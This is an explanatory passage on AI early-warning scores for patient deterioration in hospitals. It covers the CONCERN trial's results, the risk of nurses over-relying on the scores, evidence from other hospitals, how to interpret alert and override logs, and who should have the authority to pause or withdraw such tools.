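CONCERN could help a patient like the man in bed 2. His vital signs are still normal, but suppose the night nurse has taken them three times since midnight and given him extra pain relief. If his CONCERN score turned red, it would give the surgeon a reason to come that an ordinary score would not. CONCERN could do little for a patient nobody had worried about yet, but it could alert the next nurse to a colleague's worry.

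The trial randomised 74 units in two American health systems and covered 60,893 hospital encounters. The tool ran in every unit, but in some it ran in silent mode, with its scores hidden from staff, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah (2019). The entry gives dates from July 2020 to October 2022 and lists four hospitals in Massachusetts and New York. The trial excluded stays of under 24 hours and several kinds of unit, including cancer, maternity, children's and psychiatric. The published protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, planned three phases over one year, and the registry entry describes refining the tool between phases.

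| Outcome | Units that saw the scores, compared with silent units |
|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 0.55% against 0.95% |
| Risk of death at any given moment, adjusted | 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) |
| Length of stay, adjusted and corrected | 4% shorter (1% to 7%) |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Transfer to intensive care | About 25% more likely |

NEJM Journal Watch reports the death rates, which amount to four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Liu's summary for JournalFeed, a medical news service, gives the adjusted risk of death. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's April 2025 press release, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, gives the figures for sepsis and intensive care.

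According to the press release, CONCERN also shortened the average stay by more than half a day, but Rossetti and colleagues have since corrected their length-of-stay result. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, give the corrected ratio as 0.96, compared with 0.91 in Liu's earlier summary. A ratio of 0.96 is a 4% reduction, or about five hours on a five-day stay.

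Randomisation makes it unlikely that sicker patients in the silent units explain the whole difference in deaths. But a reduction of more than a third is surprisingly large for a coloured display that interrupts nobody, and the people who developed the tool also led the trial. Staff in the units with visible scores knew they had them and may have watched all their patients more closely. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on an effect of this size.

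### If nurses start to rely on the score

CONCERN also has a weakness that scores based on vital signs largely avoid. Its input is nurses' checking, which may change once they can see the score. If a nurse comes to treat a green score as permission to skip an extra check, the record shows fewer extra checks, the score stays green, and the next nurse has even less reason to look.

An example with invented figures shows how a hospital could overlook this. A simplified tool raises an alert whenever a nurse has made unscheduled checks, and 20 deteriorations occur over 1,000 patient-days. After a year, nurses who rely on the tool make half as many unscheduled checks on every kind of patient.

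| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 12 | 6 |
| False alerts | 98 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 11% |
| Deteriorations without an alert | 8 | 14 |

A manager who looked only at the alerts would see half as many as before, with no loss of accuracy, and might conclude that the ward was doing well.

The opposite could also happen. If a yellow score leads to hourly observations, those observations may keep the score yellow after the patient has recovered. Nurses who know how the tool works might also chart extra checks to get a doctor's attention. Gleason suggests this could be good because it would give nurses a more effective way to show their worry. But it would stop working if they did it for most of their patients.

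Charting habits affect the signal even when nurses aren't thinking about the tool. Gleason told CODEX Learning Hub that charting varies between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that staff on a busy shift may enter vital signs long after taking them. Nurses in the Black Book survey reported workarounds, such as changing when they document to avoid negative flags, which would also distort the signal.

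A hospital can look for such changes by counting unscheduled checks per patient-day before and after the scores appear, and comparing the trend with that in units still in silent mode. Without that comparison, it could mistake the effect of a staff shortage or a run of healthier patients for reliance on the score.

### Evidence from other hospitals

At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, nurses who receive alerts from a deterioration model contact the rapid response team on the patient's unit. The team assesses the patient and agrees on a plan with the doctor. Kaiser introduced the system in 21 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. TechTarget reports that 17.7% of patients went to intensive care with the system in place, compared with 20.9% without it, and that stays averaged 6.7 days, compared with 7.5. Because the comparison was not randomised, other changes in care over those years could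 explain part of the difference.

The Kaiser nurse Elven Mitchell may have been describing the same system when he complained of false alerts. If so, both accounts can be right, since patients could benefit on average while some nurses lost a lot of time.

Kaiser had fewer transfers to intensive care and the CONCERN trial had more, yet both sets of researchers reported better outcomes. Yin and colleagues explain that fewer transfers may mean that staff prevented deterioration or avoided unnecessary intensive care, while more may mean that they recognised illness earlier. Evaluators therefore have to consider transfers alongside deaths, cardiac arrests and delays in calling for help. It is also hard to tell whether a patient who was moved early needed to be moved, a question Gleason raised in her interview although she was enthusiastic about the trial.

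Trials of similar tools have been much less conclusive than the CONCERN trial. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems for spotting deterioration outside intensive care. For scores from statistical or machine-learning models, the pooled odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. The main analysis left out CONCERN because its trial included both ordinary wards and intensive care. No trial had compared these scores directly with fixed rules or with continuous monitoring, and Yin and colleagues advise hospitals not to choose a system by its type of algorithm alone.

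In CoMET, one of the pooled trials, some beds had a risk display and others did not, and clinicians tended to move patients they thought were sicker to the beds with the display. That would make the display look less effective than it was. Randomising whole wards makes such moves harder.

More evidence should come from South Korea. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of patients get the tool at staggered times in random order. Several of the investigators work for VUNO, a medical AI company, so it would help if independent researchers checked the analysis.

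### Better outcomes and preserved judgement

Before a hospital starts to use a tool, it needs to know whether the benefit depends on staff it doesn't have, and what nurses will do when the tool fails. It can start without knowing exactly how the tool prevents deaths.

A score can help patients by redirecting nurses' attention. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration system whose risk information charge nurses and bedside nurses used to monitor and assign patients. If a charge nurse gives the sickest patients to colleagues with lighter loads, those patients may do better because their nurses have more time for them. A hospital with no staff to spare can't get this benefit just by buying the software.

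The CHARTwatch study covered 13,649 admissions to general medicine, before and after the alerts began, and 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that never had them. The specialist wards help to rule out changes that affected the whole hospital, such as a recruitment drive, but they can't show whether patients benefited from the predictions or from the extra attention that came with them. A trial could test this by giving a third group of wards the same number of extra visits, for patients the nurses chose themselves. If those patients did as well as those on the wards with alerts, the hospital should fund the visits instead of the software.

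Average death rates also can't show whether nurses kept using their own judgement. Four fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions could mean that four patients were saved and nobody was harmed, or that seven were saved and three died because a low score reassured a nurse.

A trial with silent control units allows a more direct check, because the tool records a score for every patient in both groups. Investigators could identify patients who deteriorated despite a low score and compare how long nurses in each group took to call for help. If nurses took an average of two hours when they couldn't see the score and four hours when they could, they had probably relied on the low score instead of their own judgement. This comparison works best for scores based on vital signs. CONCERN uses nurses' checks as an input, and seeing the score could change those checks, so a low score might not mean the same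 thing in both groups.

### Reading the logs

Once every ward has the tool, the hospital has no comparison group and depends mostly on logs. The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the alerts are good, that nurses accept whatever appears, or that they are afraid to override them. A high rate may mean that the alerts are poor or that nurses are good at recognising false ones. The next table compares two invented wards, each with 100 alerts, 15 of them true.

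| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 60 | 10 |
| True alerts followed | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| False alerts overridden | 59 of 85 | 5 of 85 |

Ward B looks more compliant, but its nurses respond worse to both true and false alerts. The hospital can find this out only by reviewing patients' charts alongside the override log. Before reading what happened to the patient, reviewers should judge whether the override was reasonable given what the nurse knew at the time, because hindsight makes almost any missed illness look obvious.

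The alert log doesn't include patients who deteriorated without an alert, so the hospital needs a separate list of them, which it can compile from deaths, cardiac arrests, emergency calls and unplanned transfers to intensive care. For each patient, reviewers should note when the first sign appeared in the chart, when a nurse last examined the patient, and when someone called for help. If the delay between the first sign and the call has grown since the silent period, nurses may be taking false reassurance from low scores. A single ward has too few of these cases to show a trend, so the hospital should combine cases across wards.

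This is a manageable amount of work. Ten wards like the 25-bed one in the earlier example would have about 1,140 alerts and 40 deteriorations without an alert in 40 days. Suppose reviewers read the charts of all 40 patients who deteriorated without an alert, the 15 or so whose overridden alerts turned out to be true, and a random 45 from the remaining alerts. At 15 minutes per chart, these 100 or so reviews would take about 25 hours.

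Other common measures are misleading in their own ways.

| Measure | Apparent good news | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of alerts | It falls | Part of the data supply has failed |
| Time to acknowledge an alert | It is short | Nurses silence the phone and stay where they are |
| Time to reach the patient | It is short | Other patients wait longer |
| Positive predictive value | It rises | The hospital raised the threshold and now misses more patients |
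| Incident reports about the tool | There are few | Nurses think reporting is useless or risky |

Positive predictive value can also fall because a tool is working. Suppose 16 of 114 alerts concern patients who would deteriorate without help, and nurses prevent six of those cases by acting in time. Only 10 alerts will then count as true, and the value will drop from 14% to 9%. If the hospital responded by raising the alert threshold, it would lose some of the alerts that had helped.

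Yin and colleagues recommend that trials measure alert burden, workload, time to bedside assessment, reasons for not responding, and how far alerts change decisions. The last two are also worth collecting in routine use because they come closest to showing what the nurse was thinking. Asking a few nurses each week a short question, such as "What would you have done without the alert?", would give a rough idea of their thinking.

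Some failures don't appear in any log because the recorded data are wrong. In the opinion piece *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason point out that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen, are less accurate on darker skin. They cite research on patients whose readings looked normal when their oxygen was low. In the four hours before such a reading, nurses were 48% more likely to have documented contacting a doctor or other provider. A risk score that uses the false reading will stay too low for these patients, even though the nurse may suspect something is wrong. Hospitals should therefore compare missed deteriorations between groups of patients, and check oxygen readings against blood samples where available.

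### Who may pause a tool?

If the deterioration scores on a ward stop updating at two in the morning, the nurse in charge should be able to take them off the screen at once and go back to a fixed-points score, without waiting for a committee. Pausing a tool that works also has a downside, so the pause should cover only her ward and last only until an on-call specialist has looked at the problem. The ward also has to practise working without the tool before a failure happens.

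A committee that sees the chart reviews is well suited to handling slower problems, such as a gradual rise in missed deteriorations. It needs the power both to recommend improvements and to withdraw a tool, as UC Davis did with the BioButton sensor.

Alqaisi and colleagues call for nurses to take part in buying and introducing AI tools, and for hospitals to set up escalation pathways and monitor safety events. An earlier review they cite found that nurses had largely been left out of designing the technology. It is useful to have the chief nursing officer on the oversight committee, but the committee also needs members who have recently carried the alert phone on a night shift. These members should have a vote on whether to pause or restart a tool, and paid time to prepare.

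Incident reports should state the tool's version, what it displayed, and what the nurse observed and did. Reports of errors that a nurse caught are as useful as reports of harm, since the next nurse may not catch the same error. Because some nurses are reluctant to report near misses, hospitals should keep these reports out of performance reviews and tell nurses what changed as a result.

Accrediting bodies have begun to ask for similar arrangements. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, quality monitoring after a tool is introduced, risk and bias assessment, staff training, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance was voluntary when it appeared and was not a condition of accreditation.

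The hospital should return the tool to silent mode after an update, even if the screen looks the same. It can run the new version alongside the old one, without showing nurses the new output, and review the patients on whom the two disagree. If they disagree on 30 of every 1,000 patient-days, reviewers can read all 30 charts. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake, a few nurses should encounter it in simulation before the switch. The other nurses need to hear, in a sentence or two at handover, which patients the score now tends to miss.
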